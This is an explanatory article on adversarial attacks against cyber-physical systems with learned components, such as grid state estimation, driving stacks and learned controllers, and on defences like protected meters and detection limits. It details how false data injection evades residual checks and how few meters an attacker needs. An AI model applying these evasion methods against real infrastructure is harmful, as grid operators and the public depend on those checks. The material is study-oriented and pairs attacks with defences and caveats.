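# Automatically derived attacks on cyber-physical systems with learned components

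## What is a cyber-physical system with learned components, and what counts as an attack on one?

A cyber-physical system is a physical process that computers monitor and control through sensors and actuators. Power grids, cars, chemical plants and many medical devices are examples. Olowononi, Rawat and Liu (2021) explain in *Resilient Machine Learning for Networked Cyber Physical Systems* that these systems differ from ordinary sensor networks because the computers use the readings to move something in the physical world. Many of these systems now contain learned components, which are parts trained on data, such as a camera model that recognises pedestrians or a forecast of tomorrow's electricity demand. Small, deliberate changes to the input can make a learned component produce a wrong output, which may cause a collision in a car or a blackout in a grid. Researchers and testers now use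 algorithms to find those changes, partly to repair weaknesses early and partly to measure how well defences work.

Olowononi and colleagues sort the field into vehicles, industry, medicine and power grids. Wang, Ko and colleagues (2023), in *Evasion Attack and Defense on Machine Learning Models in Cyber-Physical Systems*, add smart homes, emergency response and agriculture. They judged that research on fooling learned models in these settings was still at an early stage compared with computer vision. They also noted that real incidents of this kind were rare, and thought this was because few cyber-physical systems yet relied on such models.

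### The closed loop

In a cyber-physical system, sensor readings determine the system's actions, and those actions change the next readings. Engineers call this cycle a closed loop, and it explains almost everything distinctive about attacks on these systems.

On a local electricity network, the voltage sags in the early evening as people come home and demand rises. Meters send their readings to a control centre, where software runs state estimation (computing the grid's condition from redundant, noisy meter readings). A controller compares the estimate with the permitted range and switches equipment to raise the voltage. Once the meters report a higher value, the controller takes no further action. If one false reading gets through and makes a healthy voltage look low, the controller raises the voltage unnecessarily, and the next accurate readings come from a grid that the false one has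 changed. That can spread the harm, but it can also expose the manipulation, since other meters register the rise. *Vulnerability of Machine Learning Approaches Applied in IoT-based Smart Grid* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) places state estimation between the collection of data and the programs that use the data. An error that state estimation fails to remove therefore reaches every learned component downstream.

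In a car, the cycle runs many times a second. A camera takes a picture, a detector marks a stop sign in it, and a tracker links the marks in successive pictures as one object. A planner sets a path and a speed, a controller turns them into braking and steering, and the car slows. Later pictures show the sign from closer up, usually larger and easier to recognise, so the detector gets repeated chances to correct an early miss.

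The parts inside the loop can change from moment to moment. In the work-in-progress paper *Data Manipulation Attacks Against Machine Learning Integrated Cyber-Physical Systems*, Choi, Alfeld and Ma (2026) describe a car as a machine with a few states, such as accelerating, lane keeping and parking. Each state relies on its own models, such as a curb detector for parking or a lane detector for highway driving.

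### Where the learned components sit

| Kind of component | What goes in and what comes out | What a wrong output can do |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Camera or laser-scanner data in; objects, lanes and distances out | The planner works from a false description of the road |
| Forecasting | Past demand and weather in; expected load, wind or solar output out | Operators schedule too much or too little generation |
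| Anomaly detection | Readings or network traffic in; an alarm or no alarm out | A fault or intrusion goes unreported, or false alarms tire the staff |
| Control | The state of the process in; an action out | An actuator moves the process the wrong way |
| Operator assistant built on a language model | Logs, documents and questions in; advice in words out | Staff act on a plausible but false explanation |

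Of the systems in this literature, power grids have the longest history with machine learning. Zhang and colleagues date the first proposals to the 1970s, and list neural networks that forecast load, locate faults and control voltage, batteries and emergency responses. Another use, which doesn't fit neatly into any row of the table, is predicting whether a grid would survive a disturbance. Engineers traditionally simulate the disturbance in detail, which is slow, but a model trained on many past simulations can answer quickly. The European iTesla project built such a tool from decision trees. A learned model that is easier to query than the thing it stands in for is called a surrogate model, and attackers and testers build surrogates too.

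*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, joint guidance published in December 2025 by the American cybersecurity agency CISA and its Australian counterpart, ASD's ACSC, describes where industrial plants use learned models. Operational technology means the computers and networks that run physical equipment, as opposed to office systems. Predictive models run close to the machinery, where some local controllers already use small pre-trained models to flag anomalies or balance loads. Models one or two levels up are used to detect early signs of equipment trouble. Language models typically run in the business network, on data exported from the plant. The agencies write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology.

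Vehicles, by contrast, are moving toward models that combine perception and planning. *ReasonBreak* (2026) concerns vision-language-action models, which take in camera images, produce reasoning in words and output a driving path. In a car built around such a model, engineers can no longer test perception and planning separately.

### Who the attacker is assumed to be

Whether an attack study should worry anybody depends heavily on its threat model, a statement of what the attacker knows, can alter and wants.

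An attacker's knowledge ranges from full, through partial, to query-only, where the attacker can submit inputs and see the outputs but not the internals. Researchers often call these white-box, gray-box and black-box, but they use the labels inconsistently, so a claim that a "black-box attack" succeeds means little without knowing what the attacker knew. NIST (2025), the American standards institute, reserves "black-box" for an attacker with minimal knowledge or none, who may still be able to make queries. Wang and colleagues' survey allows a black-box attacker to have some or all of the training data, which NIST would class as gray-box. Choi and colleagues call their attacker gray-box because the attacker knows the car's states and transitions completely but, about the models inside it, knows only how often attempts to fool them succeed.

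Wang and colleagues leave white-box attacks out of their survey as unrealistic, since hardly any attacker would know a plant's model completely. NIST agrees that full knowledge is a very strong assumption but still recommends the analysis, because it shows how a system performs in the worst case. NIST's position seems safer for a defender. Wang and colleagues themselves acknowledge that inputs derived with full knowledge of one model often fool another that was built differently, so keeping a model secret protects a system less than it appears to. Keeping the data secret may protect it more. An attacker can easily obtain a whole image, but grid measurements, as Zhang and colleagues observe, come from meters scattered over a wide area and are hard to collect in full.

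Access covers when and where the attacker can interfere. Poisoning corrupts the training data or the model before use. Evasion alters the input to a trained model so that it gives a wrong output, and the altered input is called an adversarial example. The attack vector is either the set of altered inputs that produces the effect or the route by which they enter. In a cyber-physical system, the share of readings the attacker can reach and the time available both matter a great deal. An attacker who works on live data must intercept a reading, compute a change and pass the altered reading on before the control loop moves on, so Wang and colleagues expect such attacks to fail often against fast, responsive systems.

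As elsewhere in computer security, an attacker may want to make a model unusable, make it produce chosen wrong answers, or extract private information from it. Safety and continuous operation come first in plants and grids, so the survey by Wang and colleagues leaves out information theft and concentrates on wrong answers. Choi and colleagues define the goal as a physical state the attacker wants the whole car to enter, such as standing still.

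An attack is stealthy if it produces its effect without triggering the checks that would make somebody intervene. For images, the check is usually a human eye, so a change is stealthy if people don't notice it. This standard doesn't transfer well to power grids. Any pixel can take any value, and people won't notice one odd pixel among two million. But physical laws link grid measurements to one another. Power flowing into a point must flow out again, and quantities change slowly because heavy machines have inertia, so even a small change to a single reading makes it inconsistent with related readings. Zhang and colleagues set four conditions for an adversarial example in a grid: it must pass the error checks and the operators' inspection, be ready in time, obey physical law, and affect how the grid runs. If it fools the model but doesn't affect the grid, the attack has failed. They also cite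 work in which physical constraints and data checks made a learned security assessment harder to fool, which means that part of a grid's protection lies outside the model.

### A wrong output is not yet an accident

The last of those four conditions distinguishes component-level failures from system-level failures, which much of the literature conflates. A component-level failure is a wrong output from one part, while a system-level failure is an unsafe state of the whole system, such as a car past the stop line.

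A component's failure rate can be very different from the whole system's. Suppose a car's detector misses a stop sign in 70% of pictures, and its tracker discards the sign only after 20 misses in a row. If the misses were independent, the chance of missing the sign in all 20 pictures in a given run would be 0.7 to the power of 20, or about 1 in 1,250. Real misses cluster because successive pictures look alike, so the true chance would be higher. Even so, the car could stop almost every time.

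Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, tested whether attacks that fool an object detector also make a car run a stop sign. Across five pairings of a published stop-sign attack with a detector, the attacks made the detectors miss the sign in 5% to 71% of cases, about 45% on average. The team then ran a simulated car with a tracker, planner and controller at 25, 30 and 35 miles per hour, ten runs for each setting. The car never ran the stop sign, and in every case the tracker had started tracking the sign before the car needed to brake. This result is limited to those attacks and that simulated car. The same team raised the violation rate by around 70% with inputs designed against the whole driving system.

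*SoK* (2025), a systematic review of sensor attacks on autonomous vehicles, also warns that testing an attack on an oversimplified system may misstate its real effect. For example, one published attack assumed that small errors about a parked car would grow into large errors in the car's predicted path, but at least one full driving system does not predict paths for stationary objects. According to the review, errors that affect planning only indirectly, such as a missed traffic sign, lead to braking or collisions only in carefully designed scenes.

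*AD²* (2026) distinguishes between open-loop and closed-loop evaluation of driving systems. In an open-loop test, the system processes recorded sensor data and the tester compares its outputs with what an expert driver did. The outputs don't affect the recording. In a closed-loop test, the outputs steer a simulated car and so determine what the sensors deliver next. Closed-loop results are more informative but harder to interpret. In the *ReasonBreak* experiments, successful attacks clearly degraded the safety of one driving model, but not uniformly across types of incident, because a deviation from an already unstable path can mask one failure while introducing another. Simulation also has limits, and *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites the stop-sign result as a reason to run closed-loop tests on physical hardware.

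### The search that testers and attackers share

Engineers were searching for inputs that make systems fail long before adversarial examples became a concern. Falsification, a standard tool of safety testing, automatically searches for an input that makes a simulated system violate a formal requirement. Deriving an attack has the same mathematical form.

A simple example, in which one car follows another, shows why. The gap between the cars must never reach zero. At each time step *t*, a disturbance *d*ₜ acts on the system, and a simulator turns the whole sequence *d*₁, …, *d*ₜ into a run. Let *m* be the smallest gap during that run. Both the tester and the attacker look for the sequence, within a permitted set, that makes *m* as small as possible, and they have found a failure if *m* reaches zero. This is an optimisation problem, which means choosing the values that make a number as small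 or as large as the constraints allow. Finding an adversarial example for a single model is a simpler version of this problem. Given an input *x* and a model *f*, one looks for the smallest change *r* such that *f*(*x* + *r*) differs from *f*(*x*), or else limits the size of *r* and makes the model's error as large as possible. For a whole system, success is measured at the end of a run instead of at the output of one part.

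One way to search is to follow the gradient, a list of slopes showing how much the result would change if each input value rose slightly. This leads quickly towards a bad outcome, but computing the gradient exactly requires access to the model's internals. Someone who can only query the model can estimate the gradient from many nearby trials, or use a method that doesn't need it, such as a genetic algorithm, which keeps and recombines the most promising candidates.

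Long runs are difficult for all such methods because the number of possible sequences multiplies with each step. With five possible disturbances at each of 20 steps, the toy car already has about 95 trillion sequences. Stanford AI Lab's *Black Box Safety Validation* lists this growth as a main drawback of searching over whole sequences. Another drawback it lists is that the search typically fixes the sequence without using the system's state at each moment.

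Reinforcement learning uses that state. A program, the agent, tries actions in an environment, receives rewards, and learns a policy, a rule that says which action to take in each state. The usual model is a Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a reward. A discount factor below 1 makes earlier rewards worth more. With a factor of 0.9, a reward of 1 for reaching the target is worth 0.73 after three steps and 0.35 after ten, so the agent learns to take the shorter route. When the actions are manipulations and the reward comes from reaching an unsafe state, the learned policy is an attack policy. Choi and colleagues use this model for their state-machine car.

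Testers and attackers have different permitted sets. For the toy car, the tester allows anything that could plausibly happen, such as the leading car braking hard, a wet road or a noisy distance sensor. The attacker can use only what he influences, perhaps just the distance readings, and must also avoid triggering the alarms. The two sets overlap but neither contains the other, so even thorough safety testing does not quite cover attacks as a special case. Ordinary sensor noise is as likely to be too high as too low, and a tester who models it that way will hardly ever draw a long series of errors that all lean in the harmful direction, but an attacker would choose exactly that series. Conversely, a tester may find a crash caused by ice, which is a valuable finding even though no attacker could cause it.

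Probability also matters differently to testers and attackers. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) lists two tasks for the tester besides falsification: finding the most likely failure, and estimating the probability of failure, which matters for certification. Both rely on a model of how often disturbances occur in the real environment. An attacker who controls the disturbance can cause a one-in-a-billion sequence at will, so a very low estimated failure rate gives a defender little assurance against him, even if it is sound for accidents. The defender's advantage is that he can run his own simulator as often as he wishes and inspect every internal value, while an outsider usually has to build a surrogate first, which may not behave like the original.

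## How can false sensor readings pass a physics check, and how much must an attacker know?

Power-grid operators check meter readings against the laws of physics before acting on them. Methods for finding and removing faulty readings date back at least to 1970, and engineers designed them to catch broken meters. Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, proved that in the standard linear model, an attacker who knows a grid's layout and can alter enough meters can get past all such methods. They had presented the result at a conference in 2009. The proof takes a few lines of algebra. Much of the later work on hidden attacks examines how much knowledge and access an attacker needs.

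### The residual test

The operator wants to know the grid's state, a list *x* of *n* quantities from which the rest follows. In the simplest model these are voltage angles, which describe how far the alternating voltage at each point runs ahead of or behind the voltage at a reference point. Power flows along a line when the angles at its two ends differ. Most meters measure the flows, not the angles, so state estimation has to work backwards from *m* readings, the list *z*:

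*z* = *Hx* + *e*

Here *e* is the list of meter errors, and *H* is a matrix with *m* rows and *n* columns. Each row determines what one error-free meter would read in any state. Engineers compute *H* from the grid's layout and the electrical properties of its lines. The equation is a simplification called the DC power flow model. The more accurate AC model is nonlinear, takes longer to compute and sometimes fails to reach a solution.

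The estimate *x̂* is the state that minimizes the sum of the squared differences between the readings *z* and *Hx̂*, with more weight on the more accurate meters. The solution is *x̂* = (*H*ᵀ*WH*)⁻¹*H*ᵀ*Wz*, where the diagonal matrix *W* holds the weights.

Least squares produces an estimate even from nonsensical readings, so the operator also checks the residual, *z* − *Hx̂*, the part of the readings that the estimate fails to explain. The residual test sums the weighted squares of the residual and raises an alarm if the sum exceeds a threshold. If meter errors follow a normal distribution, the sum follows a chi-squared distribution with *m* − *n* degrees of freedom, where *m* − *n* is the number of spare readings, and the operator sets the threshold by choosing how many false alarms to tolerate. With no spare readings, every set of readings fits some state exactly, so the residual is always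 zero and the test detects nothing.

As a small example, suppose three meters measure the same quantity, each with a typical error of 0.1 (a variance of 0.01). There is one unknown, so *H* is a column of three ones and the estimate is the average of the readings. With two spare readings and a false-alarm rate of 5%, the threshold is about 5.99.

| Case | Readings | Estimate | Squared residual | Divided by the variance | Alarm? |
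|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 10.1, 9.9, 10.0 | 10.0 | 0.02 | 2 | No |
| All three shifted by 2 | 12.1, 11.9, 12.0 | 12.0 | 0.02 | 2 | No |
| Only two shifted by 2 | 12.1, 11.9, 10.0 | 11.33 | 2.69 | 269 | Yes |

The second row shows a false data injection attack, in which someone alters readings so that the estimate is wrong but the check still passes. Here the estimate is off by 20% and the residual is unchanged. In the third row, a single unaltered meter is enough to set off the alarm.

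### Why the error leaves no trace

Liu and colleagues generalised the second row. Suppose an attacker wants to add any list of errors *c* to the estimated state, and so adds *Hc* to the readings. Least squares then returns *x̂* + *c*. The new residual, *z* + *Hc* − *H*(*x̂* + *c*), equals the old one, *z* − *Hx̂*, because the *Hc* terms cancel. If the original readings passed the test, the altered readings pass too, whatever the threshold and however large *c* is.

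The altered readings are what the same meters would have reported if the state had actually differed by *c*, so they are consistent with one another. The more elaborate methods that engineers developed for several faulty meters whose errors happen to agree don't help either, because they too start by testing whether the residual is large.

Xiao and Weng (2026), in *Limits of Residual-Based Detection for Physically Consistent False Data Injection*, describe this geometrically. The readings that physics allows form a surface inside the much larger space of conceivable readings, and the residual is the squared distance from the actual readings to that surface. With the three meters, the surface is the straight line on which all three readings are equal. Noise keeps honest readings slightly off the line. An error that moves the readings parallel to the line leaves the distance unchanged, but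 one that moves them far enough from the line triggers the alarm.

Power grids have a less obvious kind of redundancy. Suppose three identical lines join towns A, B and C in a triangle. In the DC model, the flow from A to B plus the flow from B to C must equal the flow from A to C, because each flow is proportional to the difference between the voltage angles at its two ends. Readings of 4, 3 and 7 satisfy this rule. If an attacker raises only the first reading to 5, the readings violate it. If he also raises the third to 8, they satisfy it again, and the estimator accepts a false angle at A.

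Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026) show in *From Cycle Space to Cycle Manifold* that, in a grid with a flow meter on each line, the residual test checks only whether the readings add up around every loop. A connected grid with *m* lines and *n* connection points has *m* − *n* + 1 independent loops, so the triangle has one. A grid with only these meters and no loops would have no residual check. Redundancy among flow readings therefore depends on the shape of the network as well as the number of meters.

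### What the attacker has to reach

An attacker who can alter only some meters must find a nonzero *c* for which *Hc* is zero at every meter he can't alter. Liu and colleagues proved that such an error always exists if he controls more than *m* − *n* meters. In the three-meter example, *m* − *n* is 2, so he needs all three. If he controls fewer, whether such an error exists depends on which meters he controls.

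Tests of this attack used standard benchmark networks with 9 to 300 buses, or connection points. When the attacker controlled a random 30% of the meters, an undetectable error existed in about 60% of trials on the 300-bus network and about 10% on the 118-bus network. When he could choose his meters, four were enough on every network, even the largest, which had 1,122. Each bus connects to only a few neighbours, so a false state at one bus may change only a few readings. Because a few well-chosen meters can be enough, the share of meters an intruder might reach is a poor measure of risk for a defender.

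These experiments counted an attack as successful if it changed the estimated state. They didn't simulate how operators or automatic controls would respond, so they show failures of one component, not of the whole grid. The four-meter result assumes an attacker who accepts any error. An attacker who wanted a chosen error in one particular state variable, and didn't care what happened to the others, typically needed to control about ten meters, and up to 27 on the 300-bus network.

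An attacker who can't satisfy the condition exactly may still hide a smaller error within the noise that the test tolerates, which Liu and colleagues call a generalized attack. With the three meters, shifting two of them by an amount *s* adds two-thirds of *s*² to the squared residual. The threshold allows a total of 0.06, so any shift up to about 0.24 passes, and it moves the estimate by up to 0.16. That is much less than an error of 2, but nearly three times the random error of the average. In Liu and colleagues' simulations, with at most a tenth of the meters altered, the largest total error the attack could cause was below 1 on the 9-bus network and above 10 on the 300-bus network. Part of that growth must come from summing errors over many more state variables, and they chose the threshold and meter weights only for illustration.

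### The authors' own caveats

Liu and colleagues list several obstacles to such an attack. The attacker must know the grid's current configuration, which changes often because of maintenance and unexpected outages, and which normally only the power companies' control centres have. The attacker must also alter readings, either at the meters, many of which are in protected places, or on the way to the estimator. The effect depends on how people and programs use the estimate, and experienced operators may notice that something is wrong. The DC model also becomes inaccurate for large grids, so errors computed from it may have little effect there.

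The paper concludes from its simulations that the attacks are practical and easy to launch, but only for an attacker who already has the configuration and can change the readings. Later critics think attack studies assume both too readily. According to *Stealthy, High-Impact False Data Injection Attacks in Smart Grid* (2026), studies that assume detailed knowledge of the grid or access to the detector can overstate what an attacker knows, and studies that ignore restricted access can overstate what he can do. An outsider rarely gains write access to every sensor, and his changes have to agree with all the readings he leaves alone. The 2026 paper also objects to judging an attack only by how often it evades detection, without measuring its effect on the grid.

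### Protecting some of the meters

In the example, one uncompromised meter restored detection. *Detecting False Data Injection Attacks on DC State Estimation*, a 2010 reply to the conference paper, generalises this for the linear model. It shows that protecting a set of basic measurements, a minimal set from which the whole state can be computed, is necessary and sufficient to detect these attacks.

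Let *H*ₚ be the rows of *H* for the protected meters. An undetectable error cannot change those meters' readings, so *H*ₚ*c* must be zero. If the protected meters alone determine the state, only *c* = 0 satisfies this condition, and no undetectable attack is possible. Otherwise, some nonzero *c* also satisfies it, and an attacker who controls all the other meters can use that *c*.

The number of protected meters must therefore equal the number of state variables. This means protecting one of three meters in the example and about 300 of 1,122 (27%) on the 300-bus network, so the set is small only compared with protecting every meter. According to the 2010 paper, a defender can also verify chosen state variables independently, which eases this requirement somewhat.

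A defender who needs only certain state variables to be trustworthy can secure fewer meters. *Graphical Methods for Defense Against False-data Injection Attacks* (Bi and Zhang, 2013) looks for the smallest set of meters that protects a given group of variables. It treats this as a variant of the Steiner tree problem, which is to find the network of least total weight that connects a given set of points and may pass through others. Exact solutions take a great deal of computation on large networks, but the paper's approximate method needs much less and comes very close to the best answer.

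These guarantees assume that nobody tampers with the protected readings, either at the meter or on the way to the estimator, and that the operator's own *H* is correct. They also rule out only errors that leave no trace. The attacker with two meters out of three can still move the estimate by 0.16, but protection stops him from making the error as large as he likes.

### How much of the grid he has to know

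The original theorem assumes the attacker knows the whole matrix *H*. Li and colleagues looked for the least information that would still let him find every undetectable error. In the DC model with flow meters, they proved that he needs to know the grid's loops and, within each group of interlocking loops, the relative electrical properties of the lines. He doesn't need the absolute values, because doubling the resistance to power flow of every line in the triangle would leave the sum around the loop the same. He also doesn't need to know anything about lines that belong to no loop, or to distinguish between layouts that have the same loops.

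This requirement is smaller than the full grid model that operators guard, and an attacker may not need the model at all. Genuine readings follow the same rules over time, so an attacker with a long enough record of them can infer the rules without seeing the model. Researchers call this a "blind" attack. Li and colleagues seem to overstate the case when they call blind attacks the most realistic threat to modern grids because they need so little information. Their method for the DC model uses a history of the readings from every line, with more snapshots than there are lines, and wide-area grid measurements are hard to collect in full. They also find that earlier blind methods typically recover only a small part of the possible errors.

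The AC model makes the attack harder because the error needed to pass the check depends on the current state, whereas in a linear model the same error works in every state. Suppose one meter reports a quantity *x* and another reports its square. If *x* is 3, the readings are 3 and 9, and making *x* look like 4 means adding 1 and 7. If *x* is 5, the readings are 5 and 25, and making *x* look like 6 means adding 1 and 11. An attacker who prepared for 3 when the true value is 5 produces 6 and 32, which match no value of *x*. *Cyber-physical attack detection approaches in the wide-area measurement system* (2026), a review, concludes that an attacker who knew the operator's estimated state could evade AC state estimation, but would have difficulty obtaining that estimate in practice.

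Two recent papers that share two authors reach seemingly contradictory conclusions about the AC model. Li and colleagues write that finding the correct loops from readings alone is almost impossible because the number of candidate combinations becomes enormous. When they also had the layout, they could fit the remaining quantities. Xiao and Weng stress that the blind spot is a property of the surface of valid readings and exists whatever the attacker knows. They give a necessary condition for any alteration to stay hidden: the altered readings must fall within the threshold distance of the surface at least as often as honest readings should, given the test's false-alarm rate.

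Xiao and Weng also prove that a model trained to reproduce normal readings perfectly may not meet that condition. In their example, readings are always squares, so they are never negative. The model encodes a reading as its cube root and decodes by cubing, which reproduces every valid reading exactly. A reading of 1 has the code 1. If an attacker subtracts 1.5 from that code, the model returns −0.125, an impossible reading because it is negative. Training on normal data doesn't determine how the model behaves outside that data, so a physics check would catch many learned attacks.

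The team then built the general form of the AC equations into the model, and this did produce consistent false readings from historical data on simulated networks of 14 to 200 buses. They present it as a diagnostic tool. The two results are compatible because Li and colleagues study the recovery of every undetectable error, while this model only has to find some. A defender needs to worry about attackers who can find some. Both papers support keeping archived readings and the network layout confidential, and adding checks that don't rely on consistency among the readings.

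### Learning a plant without being caught

In state estimation, the attacker deals with one snapshot of readings at a time. A controller that runs a process over time can also check each reading against a prediction based on the previous reading and the controller's last action. To fool this check, an attacker must produce a sequence of readings that a real plant might have generated.

Studies differ in how much they assume the attacker knows. A replay attacker knows nothing about the plant and plays back recorded sensor readings. Some studies instead give the attacker a complete model, from which the attacker can generate readings statistically identical to real ones. *Algorithmic detection of false data injection attacks in cyber-physical systems* (2025) assumes that the attacker knows the plant's equations, the readings and the detection algorithm, but not the control policy, and can't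 tamper with the actuators. In *Learning-based Attacks in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Khojasteh, Khina and colleagues, 2018), the attacker can see and replace every reading and control signal, but has to learn how the plant behaves.

Their simplest plant has one state variable *X*, and at each step

*X*ₖ₊₁ = *aX*ₖ + *U*ₖ + *W*ₖ

where *U* is the control action and *W* a random disturbance. The gain *a* describes how strongly the state carries over. With a gain of 1.1, a deviation grows by 10% at every step unless the controller corrects it. The controller knows *a* exactly and the attacker doesn't. He watches for *L* steps and forms an estimate *â*. Then he takes over, steers the real plant towards destruction and shows the controller the output of a simulated plant with gain *â*. If the controller notices, it shuts the plant down.

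The controller checks each new reading *Y*ₖ₊₁ by subtracting *aY*ₖ + *U*ₖ. If the readings are genuine, only the disturbance is left, and its variance is known. If they come from a simulation with the wrong gain *â*, Khojasteh and colleagues show that over a long run the average square of the remainder settles at the known variance plus (*â* − *a*)²/*β*, where 1/*β* is the average square of the fake readings. The controller raises an alarm if this average differs from the known variance by more than *δ*, so the attacker stays hidden exactly when *â* is within √(*δβ*) of the true gain *a*. For *δ* = 0.1 and *β* = 1.1, values from one of the paper's examples, the estimate must be within about 0.33.

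From this they derive a floor under his chances. An attacker who uses ordinary least squares to estimate the gain deceives the controller with a probability of at least

1 − 2/(1 + *δβ*)^(*L*/2)

whatever the controller does, so long as the average size of the fake readings settles down. With the same values, the formula promises nothing for fewer than 14 steps of watching, then at least 75% after 40 steps and 99% after 100. In the simulations, an attacker who had watched for 8 steps did better than a replay attacker with a recording of 20.

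The defender can slow the attack by tightening *δ*. With a margin ten times smaller, the attacker needs about 380 steps instead of 40 for the same 75%. But normal disturbances also vary, and the paper's upper limit on the false-alarm rate has *δ*² in the denominator. To keep the same guarantee, the controller would have to average over a window a hundred times longer, during which the attacker controls the real plant.

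There is also a ceiling on the attacker's chances, which holds for any method of learning. It depends on the information that the signals have revealed about the gain, measured in bits, and on how uncertain he was at the start. If the gain could lie anywhere between −*R* and *R*, his probability of success is at most

(information + 1) / log₂(*R*/√(*δβ*))

The upper limit on the attacker's chance of success rises as more information leaks and falls as the range of possible gains widens. In the paper's example, with *R* = 0.9, this limit isn't very tight. It is about 69% even for an attacker with no information, whereas blind guessing would succeed about 37% of the time. Khojasteh and colleagues acknowledge the gap between their two limits and suggest that restricting the kinds of controller or learning method might narrow it.

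### A control signal that hides the plant

Because the ceiling depends on leaked information, the controller can try to leak less. Khojasteh and colleagues propose adding a "privacy-enhancing" signal to the normal control action to disrupt the attacker's learning. In one simulated plant, the attacker's success rate fell as the added random signal grew stronger. Watermarking instead hides a random signature in the control actions and checks for it in the sensor readings. It fails against an attacker who can read the control signal, because he feeds that signal into his simulated plant and the signature appears in the fake readings.

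According to the paper, strong noise can speed up some learning methods, because a plant that moves more reveals more about how it responds. The paper therefore gives a condition on the added signal under which the ceiling is sure to drop. One kind of signal that meets this condition partly cancels the movement that the plant's own dynamics and the normal control would have produced, so less of what an eavesdropper sees depends on the gain. In the paper's numerical example, this lowered the attacker's chances but worsened control performance.

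In plants with many state variables, the defender can also choose control patterns that never disturb certain parts of the plant, so that an attacker cannot learn from the signals how those parts would react. Engineers usually want the opposite, control that disturbs every part ("persistent excitation"), because they need it to identify a plant, that is, to build a model of it from its signals. The defender would therefore lose some ability to keep his own model current.

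These results rest on strong assumptions, some favoring the attacker and others the defender. The attacker sees and replaces every signal, which few intruders could do, while the controller knows its plant perfectly. The limits also apply only to a single test after a very long time, whereas a real monitor would test continuously. Khojasteh and colleagues leave open the case of an attacker who keeps learning while slowly increasing the interference, and they give no upper bound for plants with several variables.

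### When a neural network does the learning

Linear formulas describe many machines well only near their normal operating point. Khazraei, Hallyburton and colleagues (2021), in *Learning-Based Vulnerability Analysis of Cyber-Physical Systems*, examined what happens further away. Their target has a controller, an anomaly detector and a Kalman-type estimator, which predicts the state from a model and corrects the prediction with each new reading. The attacker alters only sensor readings and doesn't know the plant's equations, but can practise beforehand on a copy of the system and follow what its estimator does.

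They call an attack successful if it makes the estimate wrong by a chosen amount without raising the chance of an alarm at each step above the normal false-alarm rate. For linear plants, they restate an earlier result that an attacker can make the hidden error as large as he likes only if two conditions hold. The plant must be unstable, meaning that it runs away when nobody controls it, as a drone or a balanced stick does. For at least one of the plant's runaway motions, he must also alter every sensor that registers it. This is another form of protected measurement, because no hidden error can grow without limit if each runaway motion affects at least one trustworthy sensor.

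In such an attack, the false part of the readings must grow over time, following the plant's instability. Tests of image classifiers usually limit the size of the change and cover one input at a time. A defender who tests a controller this way would miss these growing sequences.

For nonlinear plants, the researchers trained neural networks to generate the attack sequences and tested them on simulations of an inverted pendulum, a car and a quadrotor drone. On the pendulum, attacks computed from a linear approximation always reached small estimation errors, but reached an error of 4 in only 10% of runs and never reached 8. The approximation broke down at larger errors, which triggered the detector. The learned attacks reached every error size in all 100 runs after the longest training, but none after the shortest. In an urban driving simulator whose vehicle equations the researchers didn't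 have, the learned attacks drove the car off course and into obstacles by altering only some of its sensors. The residual jumped only at the moment of collision. The attacks also worked on routes not used in training and at a slightly different sensor rate.

The paper calls one variant black-box because the attacker sees no internal values during the attack. But the attacker has already practised offline on the same estimator, so the variant wouldn't count as black-box under NIST's stricter definition. How much an operator should worry depends on whether an outsider could get a copy of the estimator, which seems easier for a mass-produced vehicle than for a one-off plant. The experiments involved no physical vehicle, and the detector was a residual test that averaged one false alarm per hundred steps. They show that this common kind of detector can raise no alarm until it is too late, but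 they didn't test other kinds.

### When the defender is learning too

Khojasteh's controller has a perfect model of its plant, but a controller trained by reinforcement learning may have no model at all. Rani and Franceschetti (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Man-in-the-Middle Attack Detection in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, asked whether such a controller could still detect that someone had replaced its sensor readings.

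The controller has only a table of learned values. For each state and action, the table holds the total discounted reward that the controller expects if it takes the action and then continues as well as it can. On average, this value should equal the immediate reward plus the discount factor *γ* times the value of the next state. Rani and Franceschetti call the difference the Bellman deviation, after the equation that expresses this relationship. The average deviation is small when the readings are genuine. When they come from an attacker's imperfect imitation of the plant, the next states occur with the wrong frequencies and the average shifts.

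The controller's own values are imperfect too. If they are wrong by at most *ε*, honest readings can produce an average deviation of up to (1 + *γ*)*ε*, and the alarm threshold has to sit there. Let *Φ* be the smallest shift that the attacker's modelling errors cause in any combination of state and action. Rani and Franceschetti prove that their method can guarantee detection without false alarms, given enough observations, if and only if

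*Φ* > 2(1 + *γ*)*ε*

They call this the information advantage condition because it holds when the defender knows the plant sufficiently better than the attacker does. With *γ* = 0.4 and *ε* = 0.1, the attacker's errors must shift the averages by more than 0.28. The condition concerns the smallest shift but the alarm responds to the largest, so the method may catch attacks that it can't guarantee to detect.

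An attacker who interferes only part of the time reduces the shift in proportion. If he is active a quarter of the time, his errors must exceed 1.12, four times the threshold for a constant attack, for the guarantee to hold. With smaller errors he can fall below the guaranteed range, although he then controls the plant for only a quarter of the time.

The condition also implies that the defender's learning time must grow in proportion to the attacker's, because both sides' errors shrink roughly with the square root of the time they spend learning. The paper proves that this detection method achieves proportional growth and that no method can do better. The multiple depends on how far ahead the controller looks. It grows with (1 + *γ*)²/(1 − *γ*)³, which is about 9 for *γ* = 0.4 and about 3,600 for *γ* = 0.9. A controller that plans for the distant future (*γ* = 0.9), as many industrial controllers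 would have to, might therefore need roughly 400 times as much data as one with *γ* = 0.4 to keep the same advantage.

The simulations supporting the theory are very small. The plant is a walker on a line of eleven positions who can try to step left, step right or stay put, but sometimes slips. The reward is highest in the middle and zero at the ends. The researchers varied how long the attacker and the controller each spent learning, and ran 1,000 trials for each combination. As the theory predicts, a straight line separated the attacks that the controller usually caught from those it usually missed. The researchers leave continuous plants and neural-network controllers to future work, though these include most of the learned controllers in vehicles and factories.

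They also leave open how to detect a genuine change in the plant after training. A worn pump would make the learned values inconsistent with the readings, much as an attacker's imitation does, so nobody could rely on the alarm unless the controller could tell wear from an attack.

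## How does automated testing find an input that makes a whole system fail?

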